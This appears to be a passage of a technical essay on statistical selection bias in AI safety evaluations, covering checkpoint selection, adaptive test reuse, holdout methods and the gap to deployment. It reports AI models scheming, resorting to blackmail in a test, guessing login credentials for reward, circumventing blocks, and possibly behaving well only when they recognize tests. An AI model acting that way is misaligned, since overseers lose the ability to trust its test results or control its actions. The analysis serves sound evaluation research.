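Efron's formula for optimism, $\frac2n\sum_i\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)$, is also a sum of covariances between something noisy and something that responds to the noise. In Efron's formula, the noise is in the training labels and the fitted values respond to it. Here the noise is in the evaluation scores and the developer's choice responds to it. Efron's factor of 2 comes from squaring the error, and a failure rate is a plain average of verdicts, so it does not appear here. Written out prompt by prompt, the selection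 bias is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i,k}\mathrm{Cov}(I_k,z_{ik})$$

This has the same form as the covariance penalty for training on a grader's verdicts, but with the choice of a checkpoint in place of the model's probability of giving an answer. A developer could not estimate it by perturbing the training labels, because the relevant verdicts are from the evaluation.

The prompt-by-prompt form also covers partial overlap. If the developer chooses on one set of prompts and reports a score on another, only the prompts in both sets contribute to the bias. Replacing half of the 500 prompts with new ones before measuring the winner would halve it. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) picked the best of four candidate models on 32 items, then used a second set of 32 to decide whether to adopt a further update of the winner, varying how many items the two sets shared. An inflated score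 for the winner makes its update look worse by comparison, so good updates are harder to recognize. The resulting loss grew almost in proportion to the overlap. When Chen and Li set the covariance between the selection score and the update's gain to zero in a statistical model of the experiment, the predicted effect disappeared.

If the choice doesn't depend on the scores, every covariance is zero and so is the bias. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) proves an upper limit on the bias when the choice depends partly or entirely on the scores. For normally distributed scores with standard error $\sigma$, the bias is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, a measure of how much the choice reveals about them. With 20 equally good checkpoints and a choice that depends entirely on their scores, $I=\log 20\approx3.0$, so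 the limit is about 2.4 standard errors. The actual bias is 1.87 standard errors if the scores are independent.

A developer can introduce the same bias with only one checkpoint. Suppose its true failure rate is 2%, and the developer will release it only if its measured rate is below 1.5%, which means at most 7 failures on 500 prompts. The checkpoint has about a 22% chance of passing. When it passes, it averages 5.9 failures, a measured rate of 1.2%.

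### The 20 checkpoints, worked through

The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean. With the standard error of 0.63 percentage points from earlier, and if the 20 scores were independent, the expected lowest would be

$$2.00-1.87\times0.626\approx0.83\%$$

A normal distribution is only approximate for counts this small. The exact binomial calculation gives an expected lowest count of 4.66 failures, or 0.93%. The selection bias is 1.07 percentage points, and the expected score is less than half the true rate.

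The covariance formula gives the same figure. Each checkpoint has a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen, and the chosen checkpoint's score averages 0.93% instead of 2%. The covariance for each checkpoint is therefore $(0.93-2.00)/20=-0.0535$ points, and the 20 covariances sum to −1.07 points.

Chance also makes the worst checkpoint look worse than it is. By the normal approximation, the highest of the 20 failure rates averages about 3.2%. The developer would see rates from under 1% to over 3% and could conclude that the best checkpoint is more than three times as safe as the worst, though the two are equally safe.

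An ordinary margin of error does not solve the problem. If the winner fails on 5 prompts, its score is 1.0% and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.9%, which excludes the true rate. With 20 independent scores, the winner has 5 or fewer failures 74% of the time, so the interval misses the true rate about that often instead of the intended 5%. For a checkpoint fixed in advance, it would miss about 7% of the time. An exact binomial interval does better because it is wider at low counts, but it still misses the true rate for 18% of winners.

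The scores are in fact correlated, as noted earlier, and this makes the bias smaller. Suppose that the scores of any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8. At a 2% failure rate, this means that two checkpoints with ten failures each have about eight of them in common. We can think of each score as a shared part, which is the same for all 20, plus a part of its own. The shared part moves every score together and cannot change which is lowest. Only the remaining 20% of the variance matters for the choice:

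$$2.00-1.87\times0.626\times\sqrt{1-0.8}\approx1.48\%$$

The bias falls to about half a point, but the uncertainty falls much less, because the selected checkpoint's score still includes the error shared by all the checkpoints. An easy set of 500 prompts makes all 20 checkpoints look safe, including the one the developer releases.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

For $K$ equally safe checkpoints with true rate $r$ and a common correlation $\rho$, the same reasoning gives

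$$\text{selection bias}\approx c_K\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $c_K$ is the expected highest of $K$ independent standard normal draws. With a true rate of 2%, the normal approximation gives:

| Checkpoints | Prompts | Correlation | Bias (points) | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.27% |
| 20 | 500 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.83% |
| 100 | 500 | 0 | 1.57 | 0.43% |
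| 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.42% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.26 | 1.74% |
| 20 | 500 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 1.48% |
| 20 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.74% |

Going from 20 to 100 checkpoints raises the bias by only about a third. An exact calculation gives a smaller increase, with an expected lowest score of 0.63% for 100 checkpoints. The number of prompts matters more, but the bias falls with the inverse square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

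The correlation of 0.8 in the running example was an assumption. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the correlation on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. They gave models with 1 billion weights the same safety training and sampled 20 answers to each prompt. Prompt-by-prompt non-refusal rates correlated at 0.984 between two models that shared a base model and differed only in the order of their later training examples, and at 0.811 between models whose base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. In the running example, these correlations would give biases of about 0.15 and 0.51 points. A developer's checkpoints usually share a base model, so 0.15 may be closer. However, the small models in the study failed much more often than 2% of the time, and rare failures may be less consistent.

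Those correlations also exclude the randomness of the answers, which most evaluations include. Suppose 96% of prompts never cause a failure and the other 4% do so half the time, for an overall rate of 2%. If the developer samples one answer per prompt, the scores from two runs of the same checkpoint correlate at only 0.49. Choosing the lowest of 20 such runs would give a score of about 1.2%, even though every run uses the same weights. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that this kind of randomness is common in refusals. Decisions flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, which is meant to make the output deterministic, and 19.4% at temperature 1.

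**Real differences in quality.** If one checkpoint is much safer than the rest, it will win on almost any sample of prompts. The choice then barely responds to luck, and the bias is close to zero. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for the intermediate cases. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true rates and $e$ the standard deviation of each score's own noise, without the part that all the scores share. If both are normally distributed, the bias is

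$$c_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

In the running example with a correlation of 0.8, $e$ is 0.28 points. Suppose the true rates now vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, instead of being equal. The chosen checkpoint then has an average true rate of 1.59% and an average score of 1.23%. It is safer than the average checkpoint, but its score still understates its failure rate by 0.36 points on average.

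When failures are rarer, the bias is smaller in percentage points but larger as a share of the true failure rate. With 20 independent scores on 500 prompts, the bias is 3.8 points at a true rate of 30%, or about an eighth of the rate. At 2%, it is more than half the rate. At 0.5%, near the rates Anthropic published for its consumer product, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the 20 checkpoints will have no failures. The developer could then report a perfect score for a model that fails on one prompt in 200.

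### What happens when someone rescores the winner

The direct way to measure selection bias is to choose a checkpoint on one set of items and score it again on another. Chang and colleagues did this in the split-half test mentioned earlier. Its 75 runs covered 24 combinations of model, data and training method and 1,038 checkpoints. The procedure for each run was as follows:

1. Split the test items into two random halves.
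2. Choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the first half.
3. Calculate how much that checkpoint improves on the final checkpoint, separately for each half.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, then average over 200 random splits.

The winner gained 1.33 points (95% interval 0.92 to 1.80) on the half used to choose it and 0.05 points (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34) on the other half. The final checkpoint was fixed in advance, so its score has no selection bias, and the difference of 1.29 points is the bias in the winner's score.

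The size of the gain also suggests that it was mostly noise. When Chang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on the full test set, it beat the final one by 0.97 points. If the gain were all sampling noise, halving the number of items should multiply it by $\sqrt2$, to 1.37, which is close to the 1.33 they found.

Another rule, which never used the correct answers, chose the checkpoint whose answers most often matched the most common answer among all the checkpoints. The gain was still 0.31 points larger on the half used to make the choice. A developer who chooses without looking at the safety verdicts can therefore still get a biased score if the rule uses the checkpoints' answers to the same prompts.

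The tasks were mathematics and commonsense questions, not safety, and the halves had 250 to 2,000 items. The 1.29 points show that the effect is real for fine-tuned checkpoints, but a safety team could not correct its own score by adding them.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *SOTA or Luck?*, which examined 14 public capability benchmarks, none of them on safety. They ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, and the top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 entries, they estimate that the leading score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. They point out that the bias persists on private benchmarks. Keeping the prompts secret prevents a developer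 from training on them, but anyone who compares many models and reports the best score will still overstate that model's performance.

Hu and Tang tested their formula on single choices among rewritten instructions for a language model. They used 8 to 256 items to choose the winner and other items to measure its real advantage over its rivals. The formula predicted how much of the winner's advantage on the first items would remain on the others, with an average error of 6.4 percentage points. When they used 16 items to choose, between 1% and 51% of the advantage remained.

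### When choosing on the evaluation did no visible harm

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* found no such inflation. The task was to make a fine-tuned model describe a hidden behavior it had acquired, and the score was the share of 100 prompts on which at least one of five sampled answers was correct. For each hidden behavior, the score on the held-out halves was within 0.003 of the score on the full bank.

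The covariance formula explains how this can happen. If the same checkpoint would win on almost any sample of prompts, its indicator $I_k$ hardly varies and its covariance with the score is close to zero. The 200 splits provide some evidence of this stability. In six of the seven settings, the checkpoint that won most often was the one that *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* had used for its main results. In the seventh, a different checkpoint won 156 splits, but it scored 0.99 on the full bank, within 0.01 of the one in the main results. A score this close to the maximum has little room to vary, which also limits the bias.

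If one checkpoint wins every split, that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the checkpoint's average score on the held-out halves must equal its score on the full prompt bank, whether its lead is real or lucky. A lucky lead on 100 prompts can persist through most random halves of them. Repeated splitting is unbiased on average over many banks, but on a single small bank the inflation can go undetected. The result is convincing only if the winning checkpoint leads by more than chance could explain, or if it also wins on new prompts.

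Choosing between an early safety checkpoint that has barely learned to refuse and a late one that refuses reliably adds almost no bias. Late checkpoints from a run that has stabilized are more like the running example, where the differences between scores are mostly noise.

### How much safety scores vary between similar models

Fine-tuning the same model twice with the same data and settings can produce quite different safety scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open models on general-purpose instructions that contained no safety questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and tested 150 checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

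Part of such a gap is measurement noise. On 440 prompts, a score near 0.78 has a standard error of about 2 points, and the highest and lowest of five independent measurements of the same rate would differ by 4.6 points on average. Fraser and colleagues also ran the evaluation five times on one model and found enough variation that a researcher's conclusion could depend on whether the model got "lucky" or "unlucky". For example, a fine-tuned model refused to insult a group of foreign students in one run and produced a xenophobic attack in another.

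But the 9-point gap probably reflects some real differences in safety between models trained with different seeds. The models answered the same prompts, so chance in the selection of prompts largely cancels when their scores are compared. Scores also differed between seeds at temperature 0, where Fraser and colleagues attribute any variation to the training seed. Real differences between candidates reduce the bias, while measurement noise increases it. A developer who sees a 9-point spread cannot tell from the spread alone how much of the winner's lead would remain in a new evaluation.

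These models had become less safe through ordinary fine-tuning, and the variation may be smaller when the training is meant to improve safety. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model to refuse more selectively, comparing two seeds for each of three training recipes. Across 12 passes through the data, the largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8 points in the rate of unnecessary refusals on a public test. Even the smaller difference exceeds the running example's entire 2% failure rate. The paper also found that more training could reduce unnecessary refusals while making the model comply with more harmful requests. It therefore recommends using the measured trade-off to choose a stopping point instead of assuming that the last checkpoint is best. This is sensible advice for finding a good model, but it introduces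 selection bias into the chosen checkpoint's scores.

The choice of grader adds an error that more prompts will not remove. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five data sets with several training settings and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered the safety prompts with a single letter, and the automated grader marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning also changed with the benchmark and the grader.

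The covariance formula assumes that each measured rate is right on average, which fails if the grader makes systematic mistakes. If the grader makes the same mistakes for every checkpoint, all the scores are off by the same amount and the choice is unaffected. If its mistakes favor some checkpoints, the developer will tend to choose those. In the multiple-choice example, the grader was too harsh, so the developer would have avoided the broken checkpoints. A grader that passed every answer without harmful content could have given a broken checkpoint the lowest failure rate. Adding more prompts does not reduce this part of the error.

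### Direct evidence on safety tasks

No published study appears to have run the matched-half test on checkpoints of a safety-tuned chat model. The nearest results come from safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless rather than answer requests.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) checked whether choosing a classifier's checkpoint on the test data had inflated its results. It compared the F1 scores of the checkpoint that did best on the test data and the one that did best on separate validation data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases and false alarms. On six tasks, including detecting jailbreaks, hate speech and toxic text, the test-chosen checkpoint scored 0 to 0.019 higher. The gap was 0.0000 for jailbreaks, because the same checkpoint scored best on both sets. It was largest for toxic text, where the classifier performed worst, with an F1 of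 only 0.29.

The second result comes from *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), which examined 12 runs of automatic prompt optimization for a model that classifies toxic comments. Each run had produced between 5 and 17 candidate instructions, and the paper measured how much better the best candidate was than the one the optimizer had returned. Choosing and scoring the best candidate on the same data would bias this difference upward. When the choice and the scoring used different halves of the test data, the best candidate's advantage was −0.001, and the results ruled out an advantage of more than 0.011. The study covered one benchmark and one model, and the candidates differed in their instructions, not their weights.

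Both results suggest that the bias can be small on a safety task, but neither involves the rare failures that make it large relative to the true rate. Developers who evaluate many checkpoints already have the data to measure the bias. With a table of one verdict for each checkpoint and prompt, they can repeat the choice on random halves of the prompts without running any model again. But at a 2% failure rate, half of a 500-prompt evaluation contains only about five failures per checkpoint, so one table would give a very imprecise estimate of the bias. A reliable estimate would require many training runs or a much larger evaluation.

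## When evaluation results also steer the training

A developer may train the model again in response to its failures and then measure it on the same 500 prompts. This adaptive reuse can bias the score more than a single choice among finished checkpoints, because the prompts also influence which checkpoints are produced.

### How the search grows from round to round

Suppose the developer trains 20 checkpoints, keeps the one with the lowest failure rate, trains 20 variants of it, and continues this way for five rounds, for a total of 100 checkpoints. If a different checkpoint had scored best in the first round, the second round would have contained 20 different variants. There are therefore 20 possible checkpoints in the first round, 400 in the second and 3.2 million in the fifth. The developer trains only 100 of them, and which 100 it trains depends on the scores on the 500 prompts.

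The effect is easiest to see when no change to the model affects its true failure rate. Suppose that rate is 2% for every checkpoint, and the developer starts from one that fails on exactly 10 of the 500 prompts. Each new checkpoint has the same result as its parent on a random 80% or so of the prompts. On each of the others, it has a new, independent 2% chance of failing. Of the 20 new checkpoints, the one with the fewest failures becomes the next parent.

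| Round | Checkpoints trained so far | Average failures of the lowest scorer | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6.6 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 40 | 4.3 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 60 | 2.7 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 80 | 1.7 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

After five rounds, the measured rate is a tenth of the true one. If the developer had trained all 100 variants from the original checkpoint in one batch, the variant with the fewest failures would have averaged 5.5, or 1.1%. Both cases involve 100 checkpoints, so a correction based on that number would be far too small for the developer who worked in rounds.

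Steering the training with evaluation results biases even the scores of checkpoints that nobody selected, unlike a single choice among finished checkpoints. In the second round of this example, the 20 new checkpoints average 7.3 failures instead of 10 because they inherit most of their parent's lucky passes, so even one picked at random would have a failure count that is too low on average. Choosing a checkpoint on one half of the prompts and rescoring it on the other would expose only the bias from the latest round, since both halves were used to choose the parent.

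In practice the developer hopes the changes make a difference, and often they will. Suppose three of the 10 failures are about drugs, and new training examples on that subject fix all three. The measured rate on the 500 prompts falls from 2.0% to 1.4%, whether the model has learned to handle drug questions in general or only questions worded much like those three. In the first case the true rate falls by a similar amount, but in the second it hardly changes.

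### What laboratories report about testing snapshots

System cards confirm that laboratories test many checkpoints, which they often call snapshots. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports evaluations throughout training, on several snapshots with full safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. The stated purpose was to track how capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk developed. These repeated measurements do not show that the scores changed the training.

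Anthropic continuously tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, for misaligned behavior during post-training, the stage that includes safety fine-tuning. At least one finding fed back into training. Some computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related cheating appeared in environments held out from training. Anthropic audited the environments and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

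Anthropic also tries to keep its alignment tests separate from training. With exceptions noted in the card, the tests do not share prompts, tooling or detailed scenario designs with training, and many cover behavior that training does not directly target. This makes it less likely that training prepared the model specifically for these tests, but the developers still see the results and can act on them.

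OpenAI reports that it deliberately reused earlier attacks when testing GPT-6 Astra. After fixing weaknesses found by jailbreak testers, it ran regression tests to check that the model resisted attacks from earlier testing periods. Passing such a test is good evidence that a repair works on the known attacks, but weak evidence about other attacks. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attackers.

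Two of its alignment evaluations did not exist until Astra had finished training, so their results cannot have steered that training. One tests whether the agent tries to get around a block after a second model has stopped a command. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The other tests whether the agent looks for a way around obstacles such as access-denied errors. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This protection lasts for only one model, because the developers of the next one will already know how Astra scored.

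Reuse can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions that the security company Gray Swan assembled from public attack competitions. Models targeted in those competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because attackers tailored their attempts to those models. Anthropic therefore left them out of the comparison. Similarly, when a developer measures progress on prompts collected from an older model's failures, the older model starts at a disadvantage, and some of the new model's lead would disappear on prompts collected without reference to either model.

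### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

In 2025 a critic of the Claude Opus 4 system card argued that using evaluation results to steer training undermines those results as evidence. As the critic read the card, the company ran the same evaluations on many snapshots and used the results to push the training toward passing them. The implicit stopping rule was to continue until a snapshot passed enough evaluations, then release it. This procedure guarantees that the released model passes most of the tests, whether or not it is well aligned.

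The critic described two kinds of bad model that would pass the tests. One is a deceptive model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them. The other has learned the tested situations as special cases and keeps the bad behavior elsewhere. A bad model could also pass without having memorized anything. It could be the first checkpoint to pass this particular set of tests by luck, while still failing similar tests as often as the other checkpoints do.

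The critic's main example was an outside evaluation by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo found so much scheming in an early snapshot that it advised against releasing that snapshot, and it did not test the final model. The company believed the final model would have done better, but the critic gave this belief little weight because the company had kept adjusting the model until its own tests looked good. The proposed remedy was a set of evaluations that played no part in development and ran only on the final snapshot. The critic recognized that if the model fails these evaluations, the developer will fix it and try again, so the results would still influence development. Such tests could at least provide feedback much less often, ideally only once.

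A contributor to the alignment assessment, speaking personally, replied that this did not describe the company's work well. The team had relied mostly on actively searching for inputs that made the model misbehave, not on fixed lists of prompts. It had also left some bad behavior without a targeted fix. For example, the model resorted to blackmail in one test scenario, and the team did not understand why. The only targeted fix available was to train on examples just like the test, which the team rejected as too narrow. The contributor added that the assessment was never meant as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The contributor thought a safety case for Opus 4 would rest mainly on claims that the model was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.

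The contributor also conceded that searching for bad inputs only moves the problem up a level, because a team can iterate until its best search finds nothing, but said the team had not iterated very hard on this release. The contributor agreed that the critic's description was accurate for some mundane behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests, which the model was trained to do.

The 500 prompts in the running example measure that same behavior. The two sides disagreed about how the company had handled unusual behavior such as blackmail, but not about refusals. So for refusals, the critic is right that a low failure rate on prompts that guided the training is partly a result of the stopping rule.

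### A case with a full record

Large laboratories do not publish a log of which results influenced which decisions, but a much smaller project did. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes building a Tamil and English chat model with 2.5 billion weights, and lists whether each set of test prompts had influenced the training data, the choice of checkpoint or neither.

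After the first round of fine-tuning, Kumaresan and colleagues' model gave no helpline number to a user who described thoughts of self-harm, and it was confused about its own identity. The team wrote training conversations about these failures and trained the model for three more short rounds. On a test of 10 messages from people in distress, replies with the helpline number rose from none after the first of those rounds to seven after the last. Fully correct answers to 15 identity questions rose from six to eight. The team treats neither result as an independent test, because the extra rounds had trained against those same items.

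They also checked 50 everyday prompts that had played no part in the training. The final checkpoint succeeded on seven that its predecessor had failed and failed on six where its predecessor had succeeded. This near-even split shows how misleading the targeted scores would be as a measure of general progress. It does not prove that the crisis replies improved only on the tested messages, because everyday chat is a different skill and 50 prompts could miss a modest change.

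For the final training run, the team fixed a selection rule in advance. To be eligible, a checkpoint had to meet three conditions:

- It translated about as well as the earlier preview model in both directions.
- It made no mistakes on the identity questions or the distress messages.
- It used software tools at least as well as the preview model.

The team was then to choose the earliest eligible checkpoint whose chat score was within two points of the best, but no checkpoint was eligible. Those from step 700 onward failed a single identity question, in which the user falsely claims that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, the name of a Google model. The team waived that question and released the checkpoint from step 700.

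The waiver was small and the team disclosed it, but it weakens the rule's guarantee. A rule fixed in advance limits the search because some outcomes lead to no release. If a team can drop a condition after seeing which candidates failed it, almost any outcome can lead to a release, and outsiders cannot tell which other conditions the team would have dropped. Kumaresan and colleagues list four more departures from their written plans. In one, they trained another round of repairs after a negative result on a test meant to decide whether to abandon that approach.

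The team's best protection was a set of 100 prompts withheld from every model until the step 700 checkpoint was frozen. On these prompts, an automated judge preferred step 700's replies to the preview model's by a net 30 percentage points (95% interval 14.5 to 45). The margin over a second earlier model was only 3 points (−12.5 to 18.5), so step 700 did not meet the team's requirement of a clear win over both. The team released it anyway. The first comparison is sound evidence that step 700 improved on the preview model, but it does not estimate how often either model fails.

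### How large the error can become

If $k$ checkpoints are fixed in advance and scored on the same $n$ prompts, the largest error among the scores grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. If each checkpoint can depend on the earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, in the worst case like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

*The Ladder* (Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, 2015) shows this with a simple attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers. The contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. The vote adds up the small advantages over chance that the kept sets have on the hidden answers. With 500 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 79%, and the best single random submission would score about 57%. The true accuracy of both is 50%.

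Developers wouldn't do this on purpose, but they do a milder version of it when they combine every change that lowered the measured failure rate without checking whether each drop was real.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both of the best-known remedies limit how much each answer reveals about the test items. Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2015) proposed the first in *The Reusable Holdout*. Applied to safety prompts, it would work as follows:

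1. The developer divides the prompts into a working set, which anyone may read and reuse, and a holdout, which only a program can see.
2. For each new checkpoint, the program calculates the failure rate on both sets.
3. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the rate on the working set.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout rate with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
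5. When the budget runs out, the holdout is retired.

If the threshold is one percentage point and a checkpoint fails on 1.8% of the working set and 2.2% of the holdout, the developer would usually see 1.8% and learn only that the two rates are close. If the rates were 0.6% and 2.2%, the developer would usually see a figure near 2.2%, a warning that the model has adapted to the working set. The noise limits how much any single holdout prompt can influence the answers, and therefore what the developer trains next. The number of checkpoints tested can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of warnings grows no faster than about the square of that size.

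Dwork and colleagues tested a reusable holdout on artificial data with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 features unrelated to the labels. An analyst kept features that seemed to predict the label on both sets. A classifier built from 500 of them scored about 63% on both the training data and an ordinary holdout, though its true accuracy was 50%. The reusable holdout gave an estimate close to 50%.

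Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for contest leaderboards, is simpler. It shows only the best score so far and updates it only when a new entry is better by more than a fixed step $\eta$, rounding the new score to a multiple of $\eta$. If the step is half a percentage point and the displayed failure rate is 2.0%, a checkpoint at 1.8% leaves the display unchanged, while one at 1.4% changes it to 1.5%.

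The Ladder works because the display can change at most about $1/\eta$ times. The number of different histories a developer could see is then roughly $(k/\eta)^{1/\eta}$, and only the logarithm of that number enters the error, which is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\eta)}{\eta\,n}}$$

A larger step reduces this error but makes the display coarser. Choosing the step so that the error and the coarseness are equal gives a total error of $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors. This total applies only to the best score so far, not to the score of every checkpoint.

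For a small safety evaluation, the guarantee is too weak to help. With 100 checkpoints and 500 prompts, $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$ is about 0.21, or 21 percentage points, when the failure rate is only 2%. This is a worst-case bound and the typical error would be much smaller, but it is still hard to choose a good step size. In the five-round example, where no checkpoint is better than another, a step of half a percentage point would let the first round's winner change the display 83% of the time. A step large enough to screen out that much chance variation would also hide most of the real improvements a developer could make from a 2% failure rate.

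Both methods also assume that the developer learns about the holdout only through the program's output. Safety teams want to read transcripts of the failures to see what went wrong, which a score doesn't show. Once they have read a holdout prompt and trained on similar examples, neither guarantee applies.

### Why image benchmarks held up

The worst case did not occur in image recognition. Researchers had tuned their models for years on the same public test images, and many suspected that the reported accuracies had become meaningless. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedures to collect new test sets for the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 benchmarks, then rescored a wide range of published models.

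Accuracy on new test images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting the old test set, the later models should have lost more accuracy than the earlier ones, but they lost less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive reuse of the old test set was not the main cause of the drop.

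Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covered more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on a public test set during the contest, but their scores on a private set decide the final ranking. The two scores mostly agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

These studies are good evidence that repeated testing need not ruin a benchmark. But scores fell by 11 points without any adaptive overfitting, which means that even a careful copy of a test can give quite different results.

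### Whether safety evaluations are as robust

One likely reason for the good results is the size of the test sets. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so at an error rate of 25%, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points, less than 1% of the rate. With so little noise to exploit, a researcher working on ImageNet could make progress mainly by building better models. In the running example, the standard error is 0.63 points on a rate of 2%, nearly a third of the rate. A safety evaluation would need about 800,000 prompts to measure a 2% failure rate with the same relative precision as ImageNet.

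*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) offers another explanation. It reports that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracies alone would imply, and chance produces smaller score differences between similar models. This should partly apply to fine-tuned checkpoints, since those with a common base model also tend to fail on the same prompts. Similarity reduces the bias added in each round, but the bias still accumulates over many rounds, as it did in the five-round example, where each variant was already highly correlated with its parent.

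Safety teams also get more detailed feedback than Kaggle contestants, who receive a score for the public test set but cannot see its answers. A safety team can read each failed prompt and write training data for it, which can improve the score far more directly than a lucky change of settings. Image researchers could have inspected their test images too, but training on close copies would have broken the field's rules. In safety work, training on examples similar to known failures is normal and often the responsible thing to do.

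The image results therefore give some reassurance about a large evaluation that reports only totals, but much less about a set of 500 prompts whose failures the team reads and repairs. A safety team could settle the question for its own evaluation by repeating Recht and colleagues' test. The team would write new prompts using the original procedure, then score a series of old checkpoints on both sets. If scores improve much less each round on the new prompts than on the old ones, the team has been fitting the evaluation.

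## From evaluation prompts to deployment

Suppose the team in the running example avoids every problem described so far. After choosing a checkpoint, it tests that checkpoint on 500 new prompts, written by the original procedure and used only once, and counts 10 failures. The 2% failure rate is an unbiased estimate of how often the model fails on such prompts under test conditions. But real users will send different prompts, and the model may behave differently when nothing suggests it is being tested.

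### The three parts of the gap

Let $Q$ be the population of prompts that the evaluation samples, and $P$ the population of inputs in real use. Let $f_{\text{test}}(x)$ be the probability that the chosen checkpoint fails on input $x$ when something marks the exchange as a test, and $f_{\text{use}}(x)$ the probability when nothing does. If the same grader judges both, the deployment error $D$ and the measured rate $\hat R$ differ by

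$$D-\hat R=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q f_{\text{test}}-\hat R}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P f_{\text{test}}-\mathbb{E}_Q f_{\text{test}}}_{\text{prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P f_{\text{use}}-\mathbb{E}_P f_{\text{test}}}_{\text{recognition}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is exact. On average, the first part equals the selection bias plus any further bias from adaptive reuse, and evaluating on fresh prompts removes it. The boundary between the other two parts is partly a convention, because a model can recognize a test only from something in its input.

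With 20 independent scores, the winner in the running example had an average measured rate of 0.93% and a true rate of 2%, so the selection part is +1.07 points. Suppose one real request in 100 resembles the evaluation prompts and the others never cause a failure. The prompts part is then −1.98 points, because the rate falls from 2% to 0.02%. If the model fails twice as often when requests show no sign of being a test, recognition adds 0.02 points. The deployment error is then 0.04%, and the published 0.93% overstates it more than twentyfold. But if the same checkpoint ran a service where attackers sent a tenth of the requests and succeeded 40% of the time, the deployment error would be at least 4%, more than four times the published figure.

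No degrees-of-freedom term can include the last two parts. Cp's penalty depends on the training labels, the fitted values and the noise variance, all of which the developer knows before deciding who will use the model. The two services above would therefore get the same penalty. Random-X error allows for new inputs, but only from the training distribution. The penalty also doesn't reflect recognition, because two models that give identical answers in training and in every test have identical covariances, even if one of them behaves badly after the tests. More data wouldn't help, because it shrinks the penalty and the selection bias toward zero but leaves the other two parts unchanged.

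### Hard prompts and ordinary use

Safety evaluators choose difficult prompts because ordinary ones seldom produce a failure. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", for example, are real conversations in which earlier models answered badly. In June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published failure rates on these prompts alongside the rates that the same graders found in ordinary ChatGPT use. The figures for GPT-5.4, released that March, include the following:

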